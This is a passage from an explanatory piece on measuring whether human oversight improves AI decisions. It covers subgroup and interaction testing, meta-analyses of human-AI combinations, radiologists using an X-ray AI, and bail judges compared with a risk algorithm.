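Using the pooled figure for every segment is also a modelling choice, because it sets B to zero and so assumes that the true effects are all the same. Taking each segment's estimate at face value sets B to one, which assumes that none of the differences between segments are due to chance. The data rarely justify either extreme.

The assumption of equal effects is also ambiguous, because an effect can be equal in relative terms but not in percentage points. If review halved the error rate on every kind of scan, it would remove 10 errors per 100 scans where the software errs 20% of the time, but only 1 where it errs 2% of the time. Kent and colleagues explain that when the rate of bad outcomes without treatment varies between groups, the effect can be constant on at most one scale. They call the common assumption that benefits and harms balance similarly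 for all patients in a trial "demonstrably false".

A failure to find differences is weak evidence that there are none. If the hospital in the cancellation example tested 1,000 scans in each arm, it would have about a 24% chance of detecting the 5-point difference between routine and unusual scans. Its 95% confidence interval would extend about 8 points either side of the estimate. A report that "the effect did not vary by scan type" would be wrong, and readers could see from the width of the interval how little the trial could have ruled out. ICEMAN does not help here because its designers meant it only for claims that a difference exists.

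Subgroup findings are hardest to judge in trials with no average effect, where it is most tempting to think that benefits and harms cancelled out. Kent and colleagues advise caution with these trials, and cite a study in which grouping patients by risk gave no clinically useful result in any of 18 of them. But they allow an exception for treatments that can both cause and prevent the same outcome. After a stroke, for example, clot-dissolving drugs can prevent disability by restoring blood flow or cause it through bleeding. Human review fits this description well, since reviewers both correct errors and introduce them.

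Some differences hidden by an average have held up when tested. Selby and colleagues describe work by Buell and colleagues on oxygen levels for patients on ventilators. Seven earlier trials had found no overall difference between higher and lower targets. A model built on one trial and tested on another identified some patients who did better with the lower target and others who did better with the higher one. However, of 12 reports in the review that modelled effects directly in trials with no overall effect, 11 claimed to have found differences, and the reviewers judged only three of those claims credible.

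### A short test for any segment

These questions apply to any claim that oversight works, or fails, in a particular segment:

1. Did chance decide which cases a person reviewed, or did the evaluator score the AI's answer and the reviewed answer on the same cases? If neither, routing could explain the result, and a small p-value is no defence.
2. Before seeing the results, did the researchers name the segment, predict the direction of the difference and give a reason? If not, the claim is a hypothesis for the next study.
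3. Does an interaction test show a difference between this segment and the other cases, after a correction for every segment, outcome and cut-off that the researchers tried?
4. Is the effect still large enough to change a decision after shrinkage?
5. Has the same difference appeared with other reviewers or at another site?

A claim that meets every criterion is a sound basis for treating the segment differently. If only replication is missing, a hospital could act on the shrunk estimate but keep a random share of the segment's cases under the old arrangement. It would then learn from its own records within a few months whether the difference was real.

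## What do the pooled studies of people working with AI show?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the source of the hotel-review and bird examples, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their AutoAnalysis update of October 2026, which covers only generative AI, draws on 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis. The averages follow the same pattern:

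| People with AI, compared with | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (370 results) | +0.53 (1,955 results) |
| The better of person and AI | −0.23 (370 results) | −0.35 (171 results) |

None of the four 95% confidence intervals includes zero. On average, people do better with AI than without it, but a person working with AI does worse than the better of the two alone. This doesn't show that human oversight makes AI worse, because the bottom row does not compare people reviewing AI against AI alone, and the results vary so widely that the average predicts little about any one use.

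For the update, AI agents searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. An auditing agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers. Even if it missed nothing, finding no errors in a sample that small is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of papers.

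The −0.35 comes from only 54 experiments. Leaving out eight outliers changes it to −0.20, which is still significantly below zero. The +0.53 may be too high, because smaller experiments tended to find larger gains. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

### What an effect of −0.23 means

The figures in the table are values of Hedges' g, which puts experiments with different outcomes on one scale:

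g = c × (mean with AI − mean in the comparison) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much participants' scores vary, and c is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A g of −0.23 means a loss of about 2 percentage points if participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, and nearly 5 if the standard deviation is 20.

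The length of the test also affects g. Some experiments scored people on 15 images and others on as many as 500. Scores on a short test are noisier, so the standard deviation is larger and the same loss gives a g closer to zero. Suppose people are right about 70% of the time and their true abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points. A loss of 4 points then gives a g of about −0.31 with 15 images and −0.74 with 500.

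### How widely the effects vary

Both meta-analyses use a random-effects model, which assumes that each experiment has its own true effect. The true effects vary around an average with variance τ², and each measured result also contains sampling error with variance s². I-squared is the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences:

I² = τ² / (τ² + s²).

This has the same form as the shrinkage factor B, with experiments in place of segments. For the update's comparison with the better of person and AI, I² is 93.8%, so sampling error accounts for only about 6% of the variation. It is not credible that the experiments all measured a single effect of −0.35.

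I² does not measure how far apart the true effects are. An I² of 93.8% means that τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, is about 3.9 times the typical standard error of a result. If that standard error is 0.1, τ is 0.39, but if it is 0.3, τ is 1.17. Higgins and López-López (2025) warn in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* that many researchers wrongly treat I² as the amount of variation. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) simulated larger and larger studies in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, and found that I² climbed to nearly 100% while the estimates of τ² stayed the same on average.

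Someone planning to introduce AI needs a prediction interval, which is the range likely to contain the true effect in a new, comparable experiment. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, give this formula for a 95% interval:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²).

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is close to 2 when there are many experiments. A confidence interval uses SE alone, so it shows only how precisely we know the average. More experiments narrow the confidence interval, but the prediction interval stays wide as long as the true effects differ.

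In the 2024 comparison with the better of person and AI, the variance of true effects between experiments (τ²) is 1.19, and the standard error of the average effect is about 0.08. The confidence interval for the average runs from −0.39 to −0.07, but the prediction interval for a new experiment runs from about −2.4 to +1.9, so a hospital could see anything from a very large loss to a very large gain. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about 42% of comparable experiments would have a positive one. Similarly, 140 of the 315 raw results for accuracy on decision tasks (44%) were positive.

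The AutoAnalysis paper doesn't report τ². If its experiments were about as precise as the earlier ones, the prediction interval around −0.35 would run from roughly −1.7 to +1.0.

### Do these averages measure oversight?

The comparison with people alone gives the assistance effect. The oversight effect requires a comparison with AI alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues reported in the supplement to the 2024 paper. The prediction intervals here apply the formula above to their figures:

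| People with AI, compared with | Average g | Confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | −0.6 to +1.9 |
| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 | −3.8 to +4.4 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | −2.4 to +1.9 |

The closest available estimate of the average oversight effect is slightly positive, although its confidence interval just includes zero. AutoAnalysis lists the comparison with AI alone as a secondary outcome, but the paper gives no figure for it.

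The better of person and AI is a tougher standard than the AI alone because it uses the person's score wherever the person is stronger. It suits an organisation that can choose any of the three arrangements. It is also slightly biased against combinations, because when the person and the AI are equally good, the standard is whichever scored higher by luck. Suppose the person, the AI and the combination all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The better of the person's and the AI's scores would average 81.7%, so the combination would appear 1.7 points worse.

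The +0.30 average combines effects in opposite directions. Where the AI was stronger alone (249 results), the combination did worse than the AI by 0.53. Where the person was stronger (121 results), it did better than the AI by 2.20. Weighted by number of results, these two effects would average below zero if the person were stronger in fewer than 19% of results, rather than the actual 33%. The sign of the average therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose to study. AI now outperforms people on many more tasks than it did in 2023, so −0.53 is the better guide for many current uses.

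Even a comparison with AI alone can miss an important reason for oversight. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one of the paper's referees objected that organisations insist on human supervision in high-stakes work because they worry about rare errors, which average performance does not capture. Vaccaro and colleagues responded by recommending measures that account for how serious each kind of error is, but many of the experiments they pooled measured only overall accuracy.

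Most of the experiments were also too short to study rare errors. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found a median of 30 trials. An AI that errs once in every 100 cases would make no errors in 74% of sessions of that length, leaving a reviewer nothing to catch.

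### Which kinds of experiment had better results

Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for moderators, which are features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects. These are the 2024 averages:

| Experiments | Results | Against the better of the two | Against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.53 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | +2.20 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.22 |
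| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +1.07 |
| Labour divided in advance | 4 | +0.22 | +0.95 |
| Labour not divided | 366 | −0.24 | +0.29 |
| Explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 | +0.28 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | +0.31 |
| Crowdworkers | 164 | −0.29 | +0.31 |
| Other participants | 206 | −0.14 | +0.28 |

The largest difference depends on whether the person or the AI performs better alone. In the update, people also gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when the AI was the better performer.

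In creation tasks, such as writing, participants produced an open-ended response. Compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone, people working with AI did significantly better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, although the average of +0.19 for creation tasks could be due to chance. A reviewer who approves or rejects an AI's output is doing a decision task, so the less favourable figure for decision tasks is usually the relevant one.

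Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the labour in advance. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, the AI classified the images for which its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and people classified the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries written by an AI, and the results scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote unaided. The update also found better results with divided labour, with a p-value of 0.031 when the comparison was with the better of people alone or the AI alone. But Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction for even two tests would require a p-value below 0.025.

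Explanations made almost no difference on average in the 2024 analysis, but their effect may depend on feedback. Berger and colleagues separated experiments by whether participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without this feedback, explanations were associated with an effect of −0.31 relative to the better of the person or the AI alone. With feedback, the estimate was +0.3, although its interval included zero. Participants may need feedback to learn when a persuasive explanation accompanies a wrong answer. The evidence is thin, because only 24 results came from experiments with both explanations and feedback, and no experiment varied the feedback. In the update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone.

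The two analyses also differ on crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit online for small paid tasks. In the update, crowdworkers gained significantly less from AI than other participants did, but the difference was not significant in the 2024 analysis.

In the 2024 data, the average effect of people working with AI, compared with the better of the two alone, rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from 2023. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. The −0.35 in the update does not continue this improvement. However, the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable, because the update excludes the older kinds of AI that made up most of the earlier data.

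### Why a pattern between studies may not hold between cases

Experimenters can randomly assign participants to conditions, but differences between experiments, such as stronger participants, clearer explanations or harder cases, were not randomly assigned. Experiments that share one of these features often share others. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore treat their moderator results in the update as exploratory.

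A further problem is the ecological fallacy, which means assuming that a pattern between groups also holds between the individuals inside them. Here the groups are experiments and the individuals are cases. Suppose two experiments measure the oversight effect on accuracy in percentage points, so that a positive number means review helped:

| Reviewers | Share of unusual scans | Effect on routine scans | Effect on unusual scans | Effect on all scans |
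|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 20% | +3 | +6 | +3.6 |
| Students | 80% | −5 | −2 | −2.6 |

In both experiments, the effect of review is 3 points better on unusual scans than on routine ones. A meta-analysis that used only the last column would instead link unusual scans to worse oversight, because the students saw more of these scans. A hospital that relied on that result might stop its senior radiologists from reviewing the scans on which they help most.

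Medical researchers know this problem well. Sending stroke patients home early with support shortened hospital stays by less in trials where more patients had a carer. *Meta-analytical methods to identify who benefits most from treatments* calls this kind of comparison "daft" because it doesn't examine whether the effect differs between individual patients with and without a carer.

Comparisons between trials can also miss real differences. *Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls* describes an analysis of a treatment for kidney transplant patients. Data on individual patients showed evidence that the treatment's effect depended on their antibody levels, but the trials' overall results did not. Hua, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *One‐stage individual participant data meta‐analysis models*, therefore recommend separating information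 within trials from information across trials.

The finding about whether the human or the AI is stronger alone is open to the same doubt. The 2024 analysis compared whole experiments, which also differed in their tasks, participants and types of AI. It therefore does not establish that, within one hospital, review helps most on the kinds of scan that radiologists read better than the software does, although that may well be true. Each g averages all the cases in an experimental condition, so gains on some cases can cancel losses on others. The prediction intervals do not include this variation between cases.

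Finding where human oversight helps requires a record of each decision, and Berger and colleagues report that few such datasets are public. They obtained trial-by-trial data from three studies. Participants in these studies learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

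## Why did AI help radiologists in some cases and harm them in others?

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without AI. The X-rays came from 324 past patients in Stanford's health system. For each patient, the radiologist used a slider to give the probability of each condition, then decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

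The researchers gave radiologists either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (such as the doctor's notes and laboratory results), or both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition. It used only the image, so radiologists with the clinical history had information that the AI lacked.

The experiment had three designs, because each has a weakness that another avoids:

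| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions | Nobody read the same patient with and without AI |
| 2 | 33 | 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember a patient |
| 3 | 35 | 50 patients without AI, then the same 50 with it | A second look may help by itself |

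The main analysis covers 41,920 assessments of two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, and doctors tend to order further tests only for patients whose radiologist suspected something. The researchers therefore asked five chest specialists at another hospital to read every case, and counted a condition as present if the average of the specialists' probabilities was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel.

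### An average near zero

The researchers compared the AI with the radiologists using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own judgement would have scored 0.88.

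Seeing the AI's predictions still made no significant difference to the radiologists' average accuracy. The researchers measured error as the distance between the reported probability and the panel's verdict, so a report of 30% for an absent condition is an error of 30 percentage points. With the X-ray alone, the average error was 22.6 points. The AI's predictions raised it by 0.3 points (95% confidence interval about −0.5 to +1.1), whereas the clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points. The predictions did influence the radiologists, moving their reports about 18% closer to the AI's.

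The average effect stays small under other standards, but its sign changes. If the panel's average probability replaces its yes-or-no verdict, the AI's predictions reduce error by 0.6 points. If the standard is the average view of other participants who saw only the X-ray, the predictions increase it by 1.9 points, though that standard favours unaided readers because it consists of unaided readings. The AI's lead over the radiologists is less robust, since it beat only 43% of them when the standard came from other participants who had the clinical history.

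Showing radiologists the AI's prediction had almost no effect on average because gains in some cases cancelled losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI put the probability of a condition below 20%, a fairly confident prediction that it was absent, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. A hospital could sort cases this way because the AI's prediction is available before the radiologist's review.

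Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by what the radiologist had reported without AI. Assistance helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been nearly certain that the condition was absent. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from sorting by the AI's prediction, because they used the same unaided report to sort the cases and as the baseline for measuring change. Suppose a radiologist's reports on a healthy patient vary between 0% and 20% from one reading to the next, with an average of 10%. If we select the readings of 0%, the next report will be about 10 points worse on average, with or without AI. This reversion to the mean could produce some of the apparent harm to confident radiologists. It doesn't affect the sorting by the AI's prediction, which is the same at every reading.

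### How a useful prediction can mislead

A radiologist who used the AI's predictions perfectly could not lose by seeing them. Such a person is a Bayesian with correct beliefs, which means that they combine evidence according to the laws of probability and know how reliable each piece of it is. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, set out the reasoning. Any decision rule available without the AI is still available with it, because a radiologist can disregard the prediction. The lowest expected loss with the AI therefore cannot be higher than the lowest expected loss without it. For real people,

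benefit of assistance = value of what the AI adds − loss from using it badly.

The first term is never negative, so assistance does harm only when the second term is larger.

The same argument applies to each kind of prediction separately. A perfect Bayesian will still be wrong about some patients, but should not do worse with the AI's prediction than without it, on average across the cases where the AI is uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that radiologists were not combining the evidence correctly.

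The researchers' measure of error makes this conclusion a little less secure. Suppose a radiologist reports 5%, but the correct probability given all the evidence is 40%. The expected error of the 5% report is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 5 = 41 points, while the expected error of a correct 40% report is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48 points. A radiologist who becomes properly unsure can therefore score worse. But the researchers also simulated a Bayesian reader on their data, and by the same measure that reader improved in every kind of case they examined.

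To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, the researchers fitted a model of how people update their beliefs:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds before.

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. A Bayesian would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own (d = 1). In the version of the model that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. Agarwal and colleagues call this error automation neglect. In this version, radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they saw, although both came largely from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues call this second error signal dependence neglect.

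Automation neglect on its own is harmless if d is 1. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight moves in the right direction but not far enough. If a quarter of the AI's evidence is enough to change the decision, all of it would be too, so a Bayesian would also have changed every decision the radiologist changed.

Signal dependence neglect can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 40%, and the AI then predicts 30%. Only about 15% of the assessed cases have the condition, so the AI's prediction looks like evidence for disease, raising the odds from 0.18 to 0.43, a factor of 2.4. A radiologist who treated that prediction as independent of what they had already seen, and gave it full weight, would multiply their own odds by 2.4 and report 62%.

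But the AI's prediction already takes the same shadow into account. If the AI usually gives more than 30% to images with a shadow like this one, its prediction is weak evidence against disease, and the correct answer might be 35%. With the estimated values of b and d, the radiologist would report 47%, which is further from the correct answer than their estimate without the AI. The real reports followed this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities with it than without it, while the simulated Bayesian gave lower ones.

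The researchers used this idea to divide the cases from designs 2 and 3 into three groups. They compared how far the AI's prediction would move a radiologist who thought it independent with how far it should move one who allowed for the overlap. Negative numbers mean that seeing the prediction reduced error:

| What the prediction should do to the radiologist's estimate | Share of cases | Observed effect, in points | Effect for a Bayesian |
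|---|---|---|---|
| Move it at least as far as it seems to | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Move it the same way, but less far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Move it the opposite way | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |
| All cases (weighted average) | 100% | +0.2 | −7.7 |

A gain of 9.5 points on a quarter of the cases almost exactly offsets smaller losses on the rest. The last column shows that perfect use of the same predictions would have reduced the radiologists' average error by about a third.

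The fitted model predicts the correct sign in all three groups, but the effects it predicts are much smaller than those observed, at −1.8, +0.1 and +2.3 points. Regression to the mean may explain part of the gap, because the radiologist's unaided report helps determine the group. In the first group, that report was often far from the best estimate, so even a second reading without AI would tend to improve on it. In the second group, the report was usually close to the best estimate, so a second reading without AI would tend to be worse.

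Signal dependence neglect has better support than automation neglect. When the researchers corrected the unaided reports for over- and underconfidence, the weight on the AI (b) rose to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologists' own judgment (d) fell to 0.64, so radiologists seemed to weight the two almost equally. The model in which radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own still fit better than the alternatives. The researchers preregistered the experiment but not this way of estimating and comparing models, so the explanation needs a test on new data.

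### Assistance and oversight had opposite patterns

Everything so far concerns the assistance effect. Against the AI alone, the picture is different, because the cases where assistance helped were cases where oversight did harm:

| AI's prediction | Effect of showing it to the radiologist | How the AI alone compared | Usually best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that disease is absent | More accurate | Better than a radiologist who saw the prediction | AI alone |
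| Uncertain | Less accurate | Worse than a radiologist | Radiologist without the prediction |

When the AI was confident that disease was absent, its prediction improved the radiologists' reports, but they gave it too little weight to do as well as the AI alone. Researchers who measured only the effect of assistance would recommend that radiologists review these cases with the AI, even though the AI did better without them.

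Radiologists had more to contribute when the AI was uncertain, but they contributed less if they saw its prediction first. In most of the uncertain cases, they did better reading the X-ray without the prediction, which meant they were replacing the AI rather than reviewing it.

The average oversight effect is harder to determine. By the panel's standard, the AI beat most unaided radiologists, and seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average, so the effect was probably negative. It might not have been negative by the standard of the other participants, under which the AI beat fewer than half of the radiologists. The effect is also hard to determine because the radiologists consulted the AI instead of reviewing its decisions.

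Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should handle each case, given the AI's prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and assumed that a false alarm was half as costly as a missed condition, the median ratio implied by the radiologists' own decisions. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed condition costs less than about $100. If it costs so much that the expense of radiologists' time hardly matters, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction.

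This result would change if radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own information according to Bayes' rule. Even if a missed condition cost $10,000, only 21% of cases would go to the AI alone, and radiologists would use its prediction in many of the others. The recommendation that radiologists and the AI work separately therefore depends on how these radiologists used the predictions, and training might change that.

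In Amin and colleagues' theoretical model, the best arrangement depends on how much of what the person and the AI know overlaps. If the overlap is small, seeing the AI's output helps even a person who ignores the overlap. If it is moderate, seeing the output of a weak AI does harm, but seeing that of a stronger one helps. If it is large, the person should never see the output, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. The radiology results look most like this last case. In all three cases, the AI alone does best once it is good enough, but this assumes that people never get better at using it.

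The calculation also treats each condition separately, although one X-ray can show several. It assumes that radiologists would read the uncertain cases as well as they did in the experiment, where those cases came mixed with easy ones. CheXpert dates from 2019, so the 51% should not be applied to newer software, which may be uncertain about fewer cases or different ones.

### Which radiologists gained?

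On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists improved with AI. A hospital would want to know in advance which ones will. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returns to this question, which Yu and colleagues studied in 2024 with 140 of the same radiologists on all 15 tasks for which the AI gave predictions.

Yu and colleagues measured error as the distance from the panel's average probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all tasks, AI's effect on individual radiologists' accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.295 points to a gain of 1.440, after shrinkage. On the single question of whether the X-ray showed any abnormality, the effect ranged from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 5.6.

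Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain from AI. When the researchers combined all three into one prediction, the radiologists expected to benefit more gained 0.070 points, while the others gained 0.091. The half of the radiologists with the higher measured effects averaged +0.47, and the other half averaged −0.36. A perfect predictor would have produced roughly this gap, though sorting people by their own results always exaggerates it somewhat.

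Skill seems a more promising predictor, since radiologists who make more errors have more to gain. But the strong relationship Yu and colleagues found between each radiologist's unaided error and their improvement on the same cases was spurious. In that comparison, each extra point of unaided error was associated with 0.357 points more benefit (p < 0.001).

Improvement is unaided error minus error with AI, so comparing improvement with unaided error puts the unaided error on both sides. For example, two radiologists might each have a true error of 10 points, with or without AI, but score 12 and 8 on their unaided cases by chance. If both then score 10 with AI, the apparently weaker radiologist will appear to have improved by 2 points and the apparently stronger one to have worsened by 2.

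Let S be the variance of the radiologists' true unaided error, V the variance that luck adds to it, and C the covariance between true unaided error and true benefit. A regression on the same cases gives

slope = (C + V) / (S + V).

If benefit is unrelated to skill, C is zero, but the slope is still V / (S + V). The slope of 0.357 includes a correction for noise in the measure of skill, and without that correction it was 0.309. Luck alone would produce a slope of 0.309 if it made up 31% of the variance in measured unaided error.

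Yu and colleagues used split sampling to remove the problem. They measured the improvement on one patient and the radiologist's skill on all the other patients, then repeated this for each patient in turn. Bad luck with one patient is unrelated to luck with the others, so V disappears from the top of the formula. It remains at the bottom, where it pulls the slope towards zero, and the researchers corrected for that separately. The slope was then no longer distinguishable from zero. The same problem arises whenever a hospital picks its worst performers for AI assistance and then sees them improve.

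The AI's errors mattered more than anything the researchers knew about the radiologists. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced radiologists' error by an average of 0.7 points when it was within 20 points of the panel's, but added 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points away. Nobody can sort cases this way in advance. The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Predictions that were 20 to 40 points too high added 2.9 points of error, while those that were 20 to 40 points too low removed 2.7. This is consistent with radiologists treating moderately high predictions as new evidence of disease.

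The larger sample gives some sign that AI's effect is related to skill after all. Martin used split sampling on all 227 radiologists and measured accuracy on yes-or-no diagnoses. Average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI, and less accurate radiologists seemed to gain more, but the p-value for that relationship was 0.052. The pattern became clearer when Martin added calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 points.

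Among radiologists with similar calibration, those who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 points more from AI. Among those with similar accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. Both differences are about as large as the average gain. An earlier experiment with online participants, which Martin co-authored, found the same pattern. The pattern makes sense, because radiologists can use advice well only if they know when their own judgement is weak.

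The calibration result is fragile, however. Calibration had no relationship with benefit when Martin analyzed it alone. In the joint analysis, its p-value was 0.026, but it rose to 0.054 when each radiologist had equal weight and to 0.25 in a group of 140 that approximates the earlier sample. This evidence is too weak for hospitals to select reviewers by calibration yet.

Radiologists may also change with practice, which a short experiment without feedback cannot show. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all.

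The radiologists may have learned to give a good tool more weight, which would correct the automation neglect seen in the experiment, or they may have started checking less carefully. Follow-up scans only partly distinguish between these explanations. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's prediction, the radiologist and the AI agreed there was no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment could have dissolved other clots before the follow-up.

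## Do some judges improve on an algorithm when most do not?

Soon after an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. These decisions are easier to evaluate than those of the radiologists who looked for blood clots, because court records later show whether each released defendant missed a court date or faced a new arrest. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used such records to compare 62 judges with the algorithm that advised them. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 reports the same figures. This comparison groups results by judge rather than by kind of case, so a court would want to know which judges' overrides to trust.

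### One algorithm and 62 judges

The judges work in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The law requires them to release most defendants and to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, earlier arrests and pending charges, and recommends detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest. The judge also sees details the algorithm does not use, such as whether the defendant is homeless. Judges usually decide from a report of this information before the hearing, which is held by video and rarely lasts five minutes.

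In 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges released 83% of defendants. They overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

A judge might override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. Only the disagreement about risk tests her judgement. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 90% of defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct rate among the 90% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in being more lenient will match that benchmark exactly.

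### Filling in the missing outcomes

The selective labels problem makes the benchmark hard to calculate, because outcomes are missing for defendants whom the algorithm would have released but the judges detained.

The city's rota offers a way around this problem. Each case goes to whichever judge is on duty, so judges who work the same kind of shift in the same period see similar defendants, almost as if cases were assigned at random. Among the 84.5% of defendants whom the algorithm would release, some judges released nearly all of those they saw and others released fewer. If a judge released all of them, we could observe the misconduct rate for the whole group, and that rate would also apply to the other judges' defendants in this group.

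Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of this group that the judge released, drew a straight line through the points and extended it to 100%. This gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% if the algorithm alone had decided. They repeated this for nine score cut-offs. The estimate is 11.5% if the algorithm releases 69% of defendants and 14.7% if it releases everyone.

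The finding depends heavily on these lines. Without them, the researchers could only assume that all or none of the detained defendants would have offended, and the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. But the lines don't have to extend far, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

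### How much worse, and how many?

On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 3.4). The judges released 83% of defendants, so for every 100 defendants, they released two more who then offended than the algorithm would have. They also jailed two more who would not have offended, because the algorithm jails the same number of people. Since the judges made more errors of both kinds, they did worse than the algorithm however the two errors are weighted.

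The researchers divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The table shows how far each group's misconduct rate was from the algorithm's, in percentage points:

| Judges | Number | Share of cases | Difference from the algorithm | Part predictable from the algorithm's inputs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 19 | 21% | −1.5 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Weaker | 43 | 79% | +3.5 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
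| All | 62 | 100% | +2.4 | +0.5 | +1.9 |

The stronger group contains every judge whose estimated probability of being worse than the algorithm is below 90%. Some of its members are therefore probably worse than the algorithm, so the group is not the same as the 10% who beat it. The researchers also sorted the judges into groups and measured those groups on the same cases, which exaggerates the gap between the groups.

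The 10% estimate is uncertain. In the raw data, 24% of judges had a lower misconduct rate than the algorithm, but some were lucky, and a correction for chance reduced the share to 10%, or about six judges. The standard error is 6 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero. The correction also assumes that the judges' true differences from the algorithm follow a normal distribution, which always implies that some judges do better than the algorithm.

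The evidence that judges differ consistently from one another is firmer. For 54 judges, the researchers used the first half of their cases to predict performance in the second half. When one judge's predicted misconduct rate, relative to the algorithm, was 1 point higher than another's, the actual rate was on average 0.69 points higher. Luck therefore can't explain all of the differences between judges, but this doesn't prove that the best judges beat the algorithm.

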